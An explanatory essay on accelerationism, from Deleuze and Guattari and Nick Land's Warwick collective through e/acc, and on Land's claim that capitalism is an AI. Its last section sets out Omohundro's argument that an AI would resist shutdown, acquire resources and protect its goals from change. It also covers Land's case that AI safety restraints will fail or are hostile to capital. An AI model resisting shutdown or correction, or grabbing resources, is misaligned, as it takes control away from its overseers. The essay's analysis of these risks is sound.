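# The influence of accelerationist philosophy on AI culture and ideology

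## What accelerationism is and how the word came to be used about AI

Accelerationism is a family of views about technology and capitalism. Accelerationists think that the two drive each other's growth, and that this growth should be faster or at least cannot be stopped. The ideas go back to French philosophy of the early 1970s. In the 1990s, a collective at Warwick University in England rebuilt them around computers, science fiction and dance music. A critic gave them the name "accelerationism" in 2008. In 2022, people online applied the name to artificial intelligence as "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement for faster and largely unregulated technological progress, especially in AI.

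The critic Steven Shaviro remarked in *No Speed Limit* (2015) that "accelerationism" seems to mean something different to each person who uses it. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) complained that few people know what accelerationists claim, and that many self-described accelerationists don't know either. Shaviro defines accelerationism as the argument that "the only way out is the way through", meaning that the way to get beyond capitalism is to push it to its extreme. This definition fits the French texts and the left-wing variant well enough, but it fits e/acc badly because e/acc's supporters are not looking for a way out of capitalism.

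### "Accelerate the process"

Later accelerationists keep going back to a short passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Much of the book attacks psychoanalysis, which it accuses of confining desire to the family. But it also presents a theory of how capitalism differs from earlier societies, and the passage makes little sense without it.

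Deleuze and Guattari argued that custom held things in place in earlier societies. It settled who could marry, who worked which land and what food was for. Capitalism, in their account, loosens all this and puts it on the market. Land becomes real estate, and the peasant who owed work to one lord becomes a worker who can sell it to anybody. They called this loosening deterritorialization, and the loss of fixed meaning that comes with it decoding. The loosening is never complete, and capitalism also ties things down again in the family, the state and goods with a price, which they called reterritorialization.

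Nick Land, the English philosopher who did most to turn the French theory into accelerationism, contrasted deterritorialization with a thermostat in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). A thermostat uses negative feedback to bring a room back to the chosen temperature when it drifts. In a positive feedback loop, each change makes the next one bigger, like the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Land thought that trade and industry drive each other in this kind of loop, and he wrote that deterritorialization "is the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about."

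In the passage, Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is the revolutionary one. Samir Amin, a Marxist economist, had advised Third World countries to withdraw from the world market, which they dismiss as a revival of fascist economics. They then suggest the opposite, going further into the market's own movement, because existing structures may not yet have loosened enough. They take the phrase "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche, who had written that people should not hinder the levelling of European man and should even speed it up. The passage ends with "we haven't seen anything yet." Land found an older precedent in Marx, who told an audience in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it "hastens the social revolution".

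Shaviro thinks readers have stretched the passage's few rhetorical questions well past what Deleuze and Guattari intended. He takes the passage as partly a provocation aimed at Amin, and points out that the Khmer Rouge adopted policies like Amin's three years later, with calamitous results. That is a fair reason to distrust withdrawal from world trade, but an event of 1975 can hardly have influenced anyone writing in 1972. The literary theorist Benjamin Noys (2014), in *Malign Velocities*, grants that the passage is one extreme moment in a book that contains other paths, but finds its recommendation explicit enough. On either reading, the theory involves both a loosening and a tying down, and the passage covers only the loosening, so when quoted alone it gives a much simpler instruction than the book supports.

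Two other French writers then tried to outdo it. Jean-François Lyotard, in *Libidinal Economy* (1974), denied that there was any desire outside capitalism to release. He wrote that English industrial workers had "enjoyed" the destruction of their bodies, families and villages in the mines and factories. He lost most of his friends on the left over the remark, and later called the work his "evil book". Jean Baudrillard, in *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976), thought all three of his rivals were still nostalgic about desire, and argued that only death could challenge the system. Noys sees a pattern in which each writer accuses the others of clinging to some exit from capitalism, until nobody can tell the radical's strategy from capital's own.

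### The collective at Warwick

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU, formed in Warwick's philosophy department in 1995 around Sadie Plant, a feminist theorist of computing, and Land, who had recently published a book on the French writer Georges Bataille. Mark Fisher, who later became one of the best-known cultural critics on the British left, was a member. So were the writer Kodwo Eshun, the philosophers Iain Hamilton Grant and Anna Greenspan, and Steve Goodman, who makes electronic music as Kode9. Grant remembered worn-out paperbacks of *Neuromancer*, William Gibson's novel about hackers and artificial intelligence, lying all over the common room.

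Its members published an alphabetical list of their interests, which included dance music, e-cash, encryption, feminism, jungle, markets, telecommunications and war. Several of them wrote doctoral theses, but most of their other work took forms that a university would not normally count, such as self-published magazines like *Abstract Culture*, performances, music and a month-long residency at a South London gallery in 1999. They wrote "theory-fiction", prose that mixes Deleuze and Guattari with *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. Fisher said that they wanted to do in writing what jungle producers did with samples. They also invented the word "hyperstition" for an idea that becomes true partly because people believe and spread it.

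Fisher later described the group's outlook as "exuberant anti-politics" and a celebration of the irrelevance of human agency. Much of that outlook came from Land, and from what he left out of his reading of *Anti-Oedipus*. Alex Williams (2013) writes in *Escape Velocities* that Deleuze and Guattari ultimately counselled caution, for fear of total destruction, while Land wanted the acceleration to be absolute. Shaviro agrees, and adds that Land ignored reterritorialization, the half of the theory in which capitalism reimposes order. Without it, the market becomes a pure force of dissolution, and Land was already writing that it would dissolve human beings too and leave machine intelligence in their place. Noys called this work "Deleuzian Thatcherism".

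The unit never had the university's formal approval. Plant gave up her academic post, Land became the driving force, and the university began to deny any connection with the group. After Land left his post too, the others could no longer use Warwick's rooms or name. They carried on from a flat in nearby Leamington Spa, and their writing turned towards the occult and numerology. Maya B. Kronic, a member who later published much of this material, said that by about 1998 the CCRU had become "quasi-cultish, quasi-religious". Land had a breakdown and dropped out of public view in the early 2000s, and the group's activity stopped, though Fisher said it was "never formally disbanded".

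### A critic supplies the name

None of these people called themselves accelerationists. Noys gave them the name, and he meant it as a criticism.

Benjamin Noys introduced the word on his blog on 20 October 2008, in a post titled *Accelerationism*. He called it "a term I've coined", unless somebody had proposed it without his knowledge (Noys, 2008). Some accounts give a later date. Shaviro dates the first use to Noys's book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). *Accelerated Times*, a report on the influence of Noys's research from the University of Chichester, where he teaches, gives the same year but adds that blog debates had already informed his definition. Eurozine's *Benjamin Noys*, an author page from before the book came out, lists the blog as his and gives September 2010 as the month of publication. The word is therefore nearly two years older than the book that made it known.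 Other bloggers picked it up in the meantime. In June 2010, Marginal Utility (2010) quoted Noys's definition and described the term as useful.

The word had already appeared in Roger Zelazny's science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), which Noys later admitted he had read.

Noys used "accelerationism" in 2008 to describe a strategy. If capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, then radicals who want it gone should strengthen those forces by making capitalism more capitalist. Noys summed this up as "the worse the better". He could see the appeal, and he traced the idea back through the playwright Bertolt Brecht to Marx. But he worried that if revolt has to work entirely through capital, the rebel may turn out to be nothing other than capital. He preferred the critic Walter Benjamin's suggestion that revolutions might be "the human race grabbing for the emergency brake."

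The phrase "the worse the better" has stuck to accelerationism, to the annoyance of accelerationists. The philosopher Peter Wolfendale protested that no contributor to the movement's main anthology held any such view. Land likes capitalism and does not expect it to collapse under its contradictions, and Deleuze and Guattari wrote that nothing has ever died of contradictions. Wolfendale has a good case based on the texts, but sympathetic writers have also encouraged the misreading. Shaviro, who is broadly sympathetic, wrote that accelerationists hope to make present conditions "explode" by exacerbating them, which is very close to the view Wolfendale says nobody holds.

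### Left, right and unconditional

Fisher had by then taught in further education, taken part in trade union work and lost his enthusiasm for markets. He invited Noys to an event on accelerationism at Goldsmiths, a London college, in September 2010, and began to use Noys's critical term "accelerationism" for a politics he wanted to pursue. A collection of Land's essays, *Fanged Noumena*, came out in 2011 and brought the CCRU new readers.

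In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", which urged the left to take over capitalism's technology and use it for ends beyond capitalism. This position is called left accelerationism. Their next book, *Inventing the Future*, kept most of the programme but dropped the word. Fisher thought they dropped it because people kept hearing it as a call to make things worse.

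Land had turned to the political right instead. He moved to Shanghai, where he worked as a journalist, and after the financial crisis he took up neoreaction, an online movement whose followers want to replace democracy with states run like companies. Its other leading figure is the American programmer and blogger Curtis Yarvin. Land's essay *The Dark Enlightenment* gave the movement its second name. Land thought democracy slowed the process he had been describing since the 1990s. The term "right accelerationism" usually refers to his position. Many who had admired his earlier work distanced themselves from his later views, largely because of what he wrote about race.

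By 2017 Land was dismissing left accelerationism as a relapse into ordinary socialism and praising some younger writers who rejected both the left and right labels. They called themselves unconditional accelerationists, or U/acc. They argued that left and right accelerationists both attach a condition to acceleration, a goal it must serve, and wrongly assume that somebody could hold it to that goal. Vincent Garton, one of these writers, argued that the processes involved are so much larger than any human agent that the revolutionary question "What is to be done?" has no answer on the scale at which people ask it. His replies to the question were "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go."

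The group called this antipraxis, from praxis, the Marxist term for acting on a theory. Critics took it as advice to do nothing, but the U/acc writers objected that it wasn't advice at all. They compared demanding an accelerationist programme to demanding a programme based on gravity. In their view, people may do whatever they think good, as long as they do not imagine that they are controlling the process.

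The argument is weakest in its comparison with gravity, because gravity continues whatever people do, while markets and laboratories consist of people doing things. U/acc writers reply that those people and their wishes are themselves products of capitalism, so nobody can steer it from outside. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the process must continue. Shaviro, writing about Marx's "tendencies" in general, uses the example of a match, which has the potential to start a fire but won't if nobody strikes it or the wind blows it out. The Italian theorist Franco Berardi made much the same objection to accelerationism as a whole, arguing that a possibility inside capitalism need not unfold and that people can slow or stop it.

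### The neo-Nazi use of the word

In the late 2010s the word also took on a quite different meaning. Militant accelerationism is a neo-Nazi strategy of provoking social collapse. Its followers believe that modern society is past saving, and they commit or encourage murder, terrorism and attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. They hope to set groups against one another until the state falls and white survivors can build their own. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to accelerationism. Police and journalists normally mean this kind of accelerationism when they call a plot accelerationist.

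The militants' strategy comes from American neo-Nazis, chiefly Joseph Tommasi in the 1970s and his associate James Mason, whose newsletter *Siege* found new readers on the Iron March web forum in the 2010s. It owes nothing to Deleuze and Guattari. Some analysts suspect that the militants got the word "accelerationism" from Land, when neoreactionaries and the far right were using the same parts of the internet. This is likely, but a shared label does not make the ideas related. Technology is central for everyone else in this history, but it hardly matters to the militants except as something to sabotage. The phrase "the worse the better" fits them much more closely than it fits the philosophers for whom Noys revived it.

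### Effective accelerationism and the argument over AI risk

In 2022, a handful of people writing online coined the name "effective accelerationism" as a joke at the expense of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to choose how to do good. Many effective altruists work on the risks of AI.

Their concern is that somebody will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, before anyone has worked out how to make an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. That problem is called alignment. They see building a superintelligence without solving it as an existential risk, a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Many effective altruists conclude that AI development needs great care and government regulation.

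Supporters of e/acc expect advanced AI to help solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change, and they regard stagnation as a greater danger than anything AI might do. They call their opponents "doomers", for fearing a catastrophe, or "decels", for wanting to decelerate. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a middle position called d/acc, which would speed up defensive and decentralising technologies in particular.

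In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) finds very few accelerationists of the original sort left. He says the word is still used in connection with far-right violence and in "the upper levels of the corporate world", by which he means e/acc. He describes e/acc's supporters as borrowing from Land and from science fiction, with the aim of spreading consciousness, or whatever replaces it, through the universe. Like Land, they treat markets and technology as a single force that regulators should leave alone. But Land expected that force to discard humanity and did not mind, whereas e/acc's supporters mostly advertise it as good for people. They have also dropped the French question that started accelerationism, which was how to get out of capitalism.

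The disagreement that matters most for AI is over whether people can steer technology, and whether they should try.

| Variant | What should speed up | Toward what end | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right accelerationism (Land) | Capitalism and technology, as one process | The process's own growth, up to machine intelligence beyond humans | Humans are a "temporary host", not the master; democracy is a brake |
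| Left accelerationism | Technology, out of capitalist hands | A society after capitalism | Should increase, through collective planning |
| Unconditional accelerationism | Nothing in particular; acceleration happens anyway | No end that anyone can set | An illusion at the scale of the whole process |
| Effective accelerationism (e/acc) | Technology in general, AI above all | Abundance, and the spread of intelligence through the universe | Regulation of AI does more harm than good |
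| d/acc | Defensive and decentralising technologies | Safety without a concentration of power | People can and should choose what to build first |
| Militant accelerationism | Social and racial conflict | Collapse, then a white ethnostate | No position on control of technology |

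## The claim that capitalism is itself an artificial intelligence

Nick Land thinks that people cannot steer technology because he believes capitalism is already an artificial intelligence. In his account, it has been assembling itself since about 1500, and the companies that now build AI are only its most recent part.

Nick Land made the claim in *Machinic Desire* (1993), an essay on *Blade Runner*, Freud and *Anti-Oedipus* later collected in *Fanged Noumena*. He wrote that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must build itself "entirely from its enemy's resources", where the enemy is humanity. In spring 1994 he gave a talk called *Meltdown* at Virtual Futures, a conference at Warwick.

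Land deliberately wrote both texts partly as science fiction. He made the argument in drier terms in *Teleoplexy*, an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology of accelerationist writing, *#ACCELERATE#* (2014), and again in his 2017 primer.

### From better machines to a "temporary host"

The argument starts with companies replacing paid workers with machines that do the same job for less, which forces competitors to buy machines too or lose business. Land's *Meltdown* describes industrial machines as substitutes for human activity recorded as a wage cost. Markets therefore reward whoever builds better machines, and machines also enlarge markets. Ocean-going ships opened up new trade, which paid for more ships, and computers have since let people buy and sell things that nobody could trade before.

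In *Teleoplexy*, Land adds an idea from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who thought that production improves by becoming more roundabout. For example, someone who fishes by hand can go hungry for a few days, make a net, and catch far more afterwards. Saving and toolmaking are the same act here, and Land concludes that under capitalism technology and commerce are a single process, which he calls "techonomic".

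Land calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the economy, meaning that the economy solves problems through buying and selling, without anybody in charge. Prices make this possible by combining information about costs, shortages and wants that no single person has. A share price also reflects a forecast, because buyers pay for what they expect the company to earn. Investors therefore fund things that don't exist yet, and expectations about a future machine affect what people build today.

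That is the sober version of the "invasion from the future", but Land often seems to mean something stranger. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona takes him to believe in retro-causality, where later events cause earlier ones. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* points out that this is the plot of the *Terminator* films. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on retro-causality.

Most economists would accept much of this, but Land disagrees with them about purpose. People first made tools to get things they wanted. As the loop tightens, he argues, the economy makes machines in order to make more machines, and the means become the end. "It grows in order to grow," Land wrote in 2017. He coined the word "teleoplexy" for this twisted purpose and said it was "indistinguishable from intelligence".

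In this account humans are only a temporary host for capital, an idea Land modelled on a theory from biology. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. Pieces of DNA formed on the clay, gradually took over the copying, and eventually no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought a comparable change was under way in how information passes between generations. Land applied the idea to capital in *Machinic Desire*. Capital, he argued, needs people to invent, work and buy only until machines can do these things. *Meltdown* more bluntly calls man "a problem, drag".

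Other writers had similar ideas before Land. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler imagined humans serving machines much as insects serve the flowers they pollinate. Jacques Camatte, a French Marxist of the 1970s, argued that capital had become independent of human will and that it was too late for a revolution to change this. But Camatte, as Mackay and Avanessian explain, wanted people to leave the capitalist world altogether, which shows that someone can agree with nearly everything Land says about capital and still hate capital.

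### How the choice of equation settles the question

Land gave no equations. The standard ones below illustrate feedback and are not a statement of his theory. Let x be the size of whatever is growing, such as the stock of machinery in an economy, and let dx/dt be its rate of change.

The thermostat's negative feedback is dx/dt = −k(x − x\*), where x\* is the target, so the pull back gets stronger with distance.

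The simplest positive feedback is dx/dt = kx, which describes a savings account with a fixed interest rate. If k is 0.05 a year, x grows by about 5 per cent every year, so the yearly increase gets larger but the percentage stays the same.

In dx/dt = kx², the percentage growth rate also rises as x grows. It is 10 per cent a year when x has doubled and 20 per cent when x has doubled again. This equation would be right if a larger stock of machines also made people better at building machines. Starting from x = 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − kt), and the denominator reaches zero after 20 years.

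Another equation, dx/dt = kx(1 − x/10), produces a logistic curve. Growth begins in almost the same way as in the savings account but slows as x approaches a ceiling of 10. In the table, all four equations start at x = 1 with k = 0.05, and the thermostat has a target of 2.

| Equation for dx/dt | What happens | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −k(x − 2) | Settles at the target | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
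| kx(1 − x/10) | Grows, then levels off at 10 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.90 | 2.32 |
| kx | Same percentage every year | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| kx² | Percentage keeps rising | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 | Infinite |

After five years, the highest figure is less than 10% above the lowest, so it would be hard to tell the equations apart using real economic data. But only the last equation has an end date. Anyone who chooses it based on the early figures is assuming that the explosion is coming without having shown it.

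Land's *Meltdown* in effect describes hyperbolic growth. It lists the dates 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, from 256 years down to one, so the series converges on 2012, a year that has since passed. A quantity that started at 1 in 1500 and doubled at each later date would fit dx/dt = kx² exactly, with k at 1/512 a year. Land called his curve "logistic", which is odd because logistic growth levels off. Below the dates he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

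The same mathematics had led to a false prediction before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a nearly identical curve to the world's population and calculated, half in jest, that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The curve closely matched the population of past centuries. But the percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since, and when the date passed, a little over eight billion people were alive.

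Land would probably object to any fixed equation. In *Circuitries* (1992), also in *Fanged Noumena*, he distinguished short-range runaways, which burn themselves out like a squeal of feedback that ends when the amplifier blows, from long-range runaways, which redesign themselves as they grow and become something different. He accused cybernetics, the science of feedback that Norbert Wiener founded, of treating every runaway as short-range and so concluding that positive feedback always ends in destruction.

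Land has a point, since an economy that runs short of wood can turn to coal, and the limits of one technology need not limit the next. But his argument requires continued growth to be unavoidable, and such substitutions only make it possible.

### Why he expects the brakes to fail

*Teleoplexy* describes modern civilisation as an explosion and government as the attempt to keep it a "controlled explosion", with regulators acting as thermostats.

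Land thinks people will always be too late, because thinking takes time and faster change leaves less time for it. He writes that by the time people agree they have a problem, doing anything about it would take too long, which he calls "a brake failure".

The third equation roughly illustrates his point. If a regulator can cut x's annual growth rate by 6 percentage points, x shrinks at x = 1, where it would otherwise grow by 5 per cent. At x = 2, where it would otherwise grow by 10 per cent, the same cut only slows its growth. Land adds that regulation itself gets weaker, because governments compete with one another and their institutions stop working under the pressure.

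If capital is already an artificial intelligence, then regulating markets and controlling AI are the same job. Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)* lists "politics as a friendly AI project" among the subjects discussed, using an older term for AI that is safe for humans. Land's early texts call the people who try to contain machine intelligence "Turing cops", after a police force in *Neuromancer*, and he sympathizes with the machines. In this view, AI safety rules are another hostile restraint on capital.

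But if brakes work early and fail late, the obvious lesson is to brake early, as many people worried about AI have concluded. A brake also doesn't have to stay at 6 per cent, since regulators can use computers too. Land wavered as well. In 1992 he thought it stupid to believe that anyone could stop the process. In *Teleoplexy* he called it "quite conceivable" that somebody would abort the process on some paths, perhaps for the sake of a friendly AI, and he allowed that left accelerationists might use the state to disrupt it. The primer, three years later, did not include these exceptions.

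### The left wants the machines without the market

Williams and Srnicek (2013), in *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, name Land alongside Marx as the model accelerationist thinker. They agree with him that competition forces companies to keep improving their technology, but they think capitalism now holds technology back. Companies fight over patents and release "marginally better consumer gadgetry", and people who once expected space travel get slightly improved phones. The economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 that people would one day work three hours a day, but Williams and Srnicek write that work has instead spread into the rest of life.

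Williams and Srnicek also accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism moves fast but always towards profit, while acceleration includes the ability to change direction. Patricia Reed, who wrote a commentary on their manifesto for Mackay and Avanessian's anthology, compares capitalism to a spinning fairground ride where the passengers are stuck to the wall and don't get anywhere.

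They propose to take over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and put them to common use, so that machines can reduce everybody's working hours. This requires planning, which in turn requires economic models and a great deal of data. Their favourite precedent is Cybersyn, which the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. According to Williams, it consisted of an economic simulator, software to check how factories were doing, an operations room, and a national network of telex machines connected to one mainframe computer. The manifesto concedes that Cybersyn and similar Soviet experiments failed, and blames the politics and technology of the time.

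The two expect planners to improvise from a range of likely outcomes given by models, not to predict everything. They are less reassuring about who would be in charge. They define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or assemblies, and they think secrecy and hierarchy have their uses. Reed found the people themselves "troublingly absent" from the text. If a plan's result is what makes it democratic, it is hard to see how anyone outside the planning office could object to it.

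Land answered that the manifesto depended on a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. He had made the point more rudely in 1993, when he compared taking markets out of an economy to curing a worker's false beliefs by removing his cerebral cortex. The objection is serious because prices give people a rough guide to which machines are worth building, and the manifesto offers only modelling and a failed Chilean experiment in their place.

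Still, Land's reply defines capital too broadly, since he says that anything able to keep feeding acceleration must "by essence" be capital. Williams points to the Soviet and American space programmes, which were huge until the 1970s. If Soviet rocket engineers were capital because they sped technology up, then "capital" no longer means markets, and the argument gives no reason to leave markets alone. If they weren't, then technology can advance quickly without capital, and the distinction is real. *Teleoplexy* further weakens Land's position by naming states, research institutions and the American National Security Agency among the places through which a machine intelligence might arrive.

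The 2013 manifesto treated AI only as the automation of "intellectual labour". Srnicek and Williams called for full automation and a basic income in *Inventing the Future* (2015), and AI has since become one of Srnicek's main subjects. He continues to ask who should own the machines in *Silicon Empires* (2025), which is about the struggle between technology companies and states to control AI.

### Whether winning makes it right

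Mark Fisher admired Land and wrote that "Land was our Nietzsche". But in *Terminator vs Avatar*, a talk that Mackay and Avanessian also printed, he argued that Land had misjudged what capitalism would become. Land expected capital to take off its human mask, but it produced retro fashion and Apple's cute advertisements instead. Fisher thought Land had made this mistake because he left out reterritorialization, half of the theory, and that capitalism could never take the mask off. He also doubted that capitalism was much like Land's free-flowing market, and called it an "anti-market" because companies the size of Microsoft and Wal-Mart dominate it.

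Fisher's remark, made more than a decade ago, that capitalism only simulates innovation has aged badly, like the manifesto's complaint about gadgets. The rest of his argument has held up better. Companies give their AI systems a friendly manner, which is another example of the human mask. And giant firms that plan internally and have power over prices are a problem for the theory if prices are how capital thinks.

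Williams collected some more technical objections. One is that computers work in separate steps and round their numbers off, while nature is continuous, so computation could never support the runaway process that Land describes. This is not convincing, because weather forecasters use exactly such rounded-off simulations and their forecasts are useful. A better objection is that Land treats theory as a stimulant, a way of feeling the process, and gives up any appeal to truth outside it. That leaves a reader no particular reason to believe the theory, even if they enjoy it.

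The fullest recent attack is the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), published by Triple Ampersand. Negarestani accuses Land of treating winning as its own justification. He argues that a price is a signal rather than a reason. It records what happened under certain conditions of power, scarcity and coercion, so somebody still has to judge whether the outcome was good.

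Negarestani adds a distinction from the philosophy of biology, between being selected and being selected for. Hearts were selected for pumping blood, and the thumping noise they make came along as a by-product. Similarly, a machine may succeed in the market because it is more intelligent, or because its maker had a patent, a subsidy or good luck. Land infers from the winners that the market was selecting for intelligence, but he does not show that it was.

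Negarestani also makes a good point about means and ends. Land argues that if people need a self-improving intelligence to get everything they want, then that intelligence is what they really want. Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but this does not mean that he wants oxygen rather than writing.

Land could accept nearly all of this without changing his position. He never promised that the outcome would be good by human standards, and a bad process can still win. Vincent Lê, an Australian philosopher who has defended him against Negarestani, says that "only time will tell". Negarestani's best answer is that people partly create the conditions of selection. A change in patent law or in the price of electricity changes which machines survive. That doesn't prove anyone can control the whole process, but it does show that crediting the outcome to the market alone leaves out some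 of the people whose decisions shaped it.

### What would count against it

When Land says that capital is an intelligence, he means that the system has its own aim, which is growth, and that it is becoming independent of people. This goes further than saying that markets process information and solve problems no single person could, which economists have long said and which needs little argument. In *Teleoplexy*, Land says that accelerationists must be able to "confirm or disconfirm" his claim and must eventually find a way to measure it, but he has not given a measurement. He ends the same essay by saying that only the finished superintelligence could fully understand the process, which would leave nobody able to check the claim.

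Part of the claim can still be tested. If the process feeds on itself as *Meltdown* describes, growth rates should keep rising. Land's dates imply five doublings between 1980 and 2011, each taking half as long as the last. World output grew by roughly 3 per cent a year over that period, more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. AI may yet raise the growth rate, and a lasting rise would be evidence for Land's curve.

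The claim about brakes can also be tested against evidence. *Meltdown* describes cloning flooding in as human security breaks down. Three decades later, many countries ban reproductive cloning, and nobody is known to have produced a cloned child. But the market for clones may be small, so a fairer test would be whether governments can keep a very profitable technology off the market for decades.

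Land's defenders can always change what would count as evidence against him. In *Capitalism as Singularity*, Lê advertises an interview on why the technological singularity "has already happened". If it happened without anybody noticing, no future event can count against the claim. In Verso's *On Nick Land*, McKenzie Wark instead reads Land "for the symptoms of the age", which makes him interesting whether or not he is right.

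The present AI boom appears to support Land, though it supports some of his claims better than others. In 1992 he guessed that machines might overtake biological intelligence within a few decades, which has held up far better than the 2012 date. He also expected heavy investment in automation and self-improving machines, but human investors seeking a return would fund these too. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article on Land's idea of capital, finds that he describes real tendencies in capitalism, but it gives good grounds for doubting that capital has become independent of human subjects. To tell whether capital is acting independently or people are simply seeking returns, one would have to find companies that kept growing with no people left who owned them, worked for them or bought what they made.

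## Whether a superintelligence would keep the goals humans give it

Land's view of capital depends partly on his belief that a machine clever enough to redesign itself would drop the goals people gave it and pursue intelligence for its own sake. Many AI risk researchers think a superintelligence could keep almost any goal, however pointless, and use all its abilities to achieve it. Land attacked their position on his blog, *Outside in*, which most readers call Xenosystems.

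### How a brilliant machine could want only paperclips

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the researchers' position the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes on a graph, with a possible mind at nearly every point. The thesis allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

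The idea resembles the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions. People can learn from facts how to get what they want, but not what to want. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts this reasoning for an AI's final goal but finds it weak when applied to how the AI pursues that goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, he imagines aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips. They would estimate how many each plan would produce and choose the plan with the highest number, and a machine could make the same calculation without being offered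 money.

This supports the weak form of the thesis, that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. Yudkowsky also states a strong form, that building such a mind involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. A LessWrong commenter tested this with the goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. The goal takes one line to write down, but a mind that must believe something false about arithmetic may be much harder to build.

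In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, can't make them once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has a reason to acquire metal, energy and computing power and to improve its own design, because each would help it make more paperclips. These instrumental goals are now called the Omohundro drives. They explain why a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. A paperclip maximiser could be a threat to people without being hostile to them, because people use up resources and might switch it off.

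Omohundro also expected an AI to protect its final goal from change. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows he would kill people after taking it. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become a poetry lover, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

### Land's argument

Land wrote "Against Orthogonality" in 2013, after arguing with Michael Anissimov, a fellow neoreactionary who had worked at MIRI. He accepted the Omohundro drives and built his case on them. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes its central claim, that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes." Together with Land's related posts, the argument runs as follows:

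1. Every final value in nature began as a means to something else and outgrew its purpose. Land calls this "hypertrophy", the medical word for the overgrowth of an organ.
2. Final values have nowhere to come from except nature.
3. The Omohundro drives are means to nearly every end, and the greatest of them is the drive to become more intelligent, because it improves all the others.
4. A mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete a mind tied to any other goal.
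5. Wherever minds compete, therefore, the survivors will pursue intelligence for its own sake.

Land lists Omohundro's drives as self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. He leaves out the protection of final goals, which is a problem for his argument. If Omohundro was right about that drive, a machine that made itself more intelligent would try to keep its original goal.

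In a later post, "Will-to-Think", Land answers with a different pill, which would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence", and thinks that anyone who says yes contradicts themselves, because they must use their intelligence to defend the answer.

A LessWrong commenter replied that Gandhi has more than two options, since he could look for a safer pill or first work out what preserving his values would mean. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who had reviewed a collection of Land's posts, answered that working this out might change his values too. She is probably right, but Gandhi could follow each step of that change and stop if it looked like a mistake, so he can trust his own reasoning without having to trust reasoning altered by a drug.

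### Overgrown means

Pollack finds Land's account of where values come from plausible. On this account, people value love, honour and loyalty because doing so helped their ancestors pass on genes, though these values may feel like eternal truths.

The overgrowth Land describes, in which a means outgrows its purpose, can produce almost any goal, including making paperclips. Suppose a company trains a machine to make paperclips in order to earn money. The machine then keeps making them long after anybody has a use for them. Land's account of how values arise therefore gives no reason to expect a love of intelligence rather than a love of paperclips, so his argument depends entirely on competition.

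Land claims that there is no point in looking outside nature for purposes. Pollack calls this a statement of faith, saying that Land may be right but can't know it. He adds that if nature has no built-in purpose, he is free to choose his own, and he would choose human happiness over the growth of intelligence. Either way, Pollack says, he is "with the monkeys", a reference to Land's description of such concerns as "monkey business".

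In "Stupid Monsters", Land offers evolution as evidence that no advanced mind can stay bound to a goal imposed from outside. Natural selection shaped human brains to spread genes, yet people use contraception and join monasteries. He dismisses the idea of a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips as "cognitive slaving to transcendent imperatives", which he thinks is impossible.

AI safety researchers use the same example to argue that training may fail to give an AI the goal its makers intended. The example supports their argument better than it supports Land's. People did escape the purpose for which evolution shaped them, but most didn't make intelligence their goal instead. They spend much of their time on food, family and entertainment.

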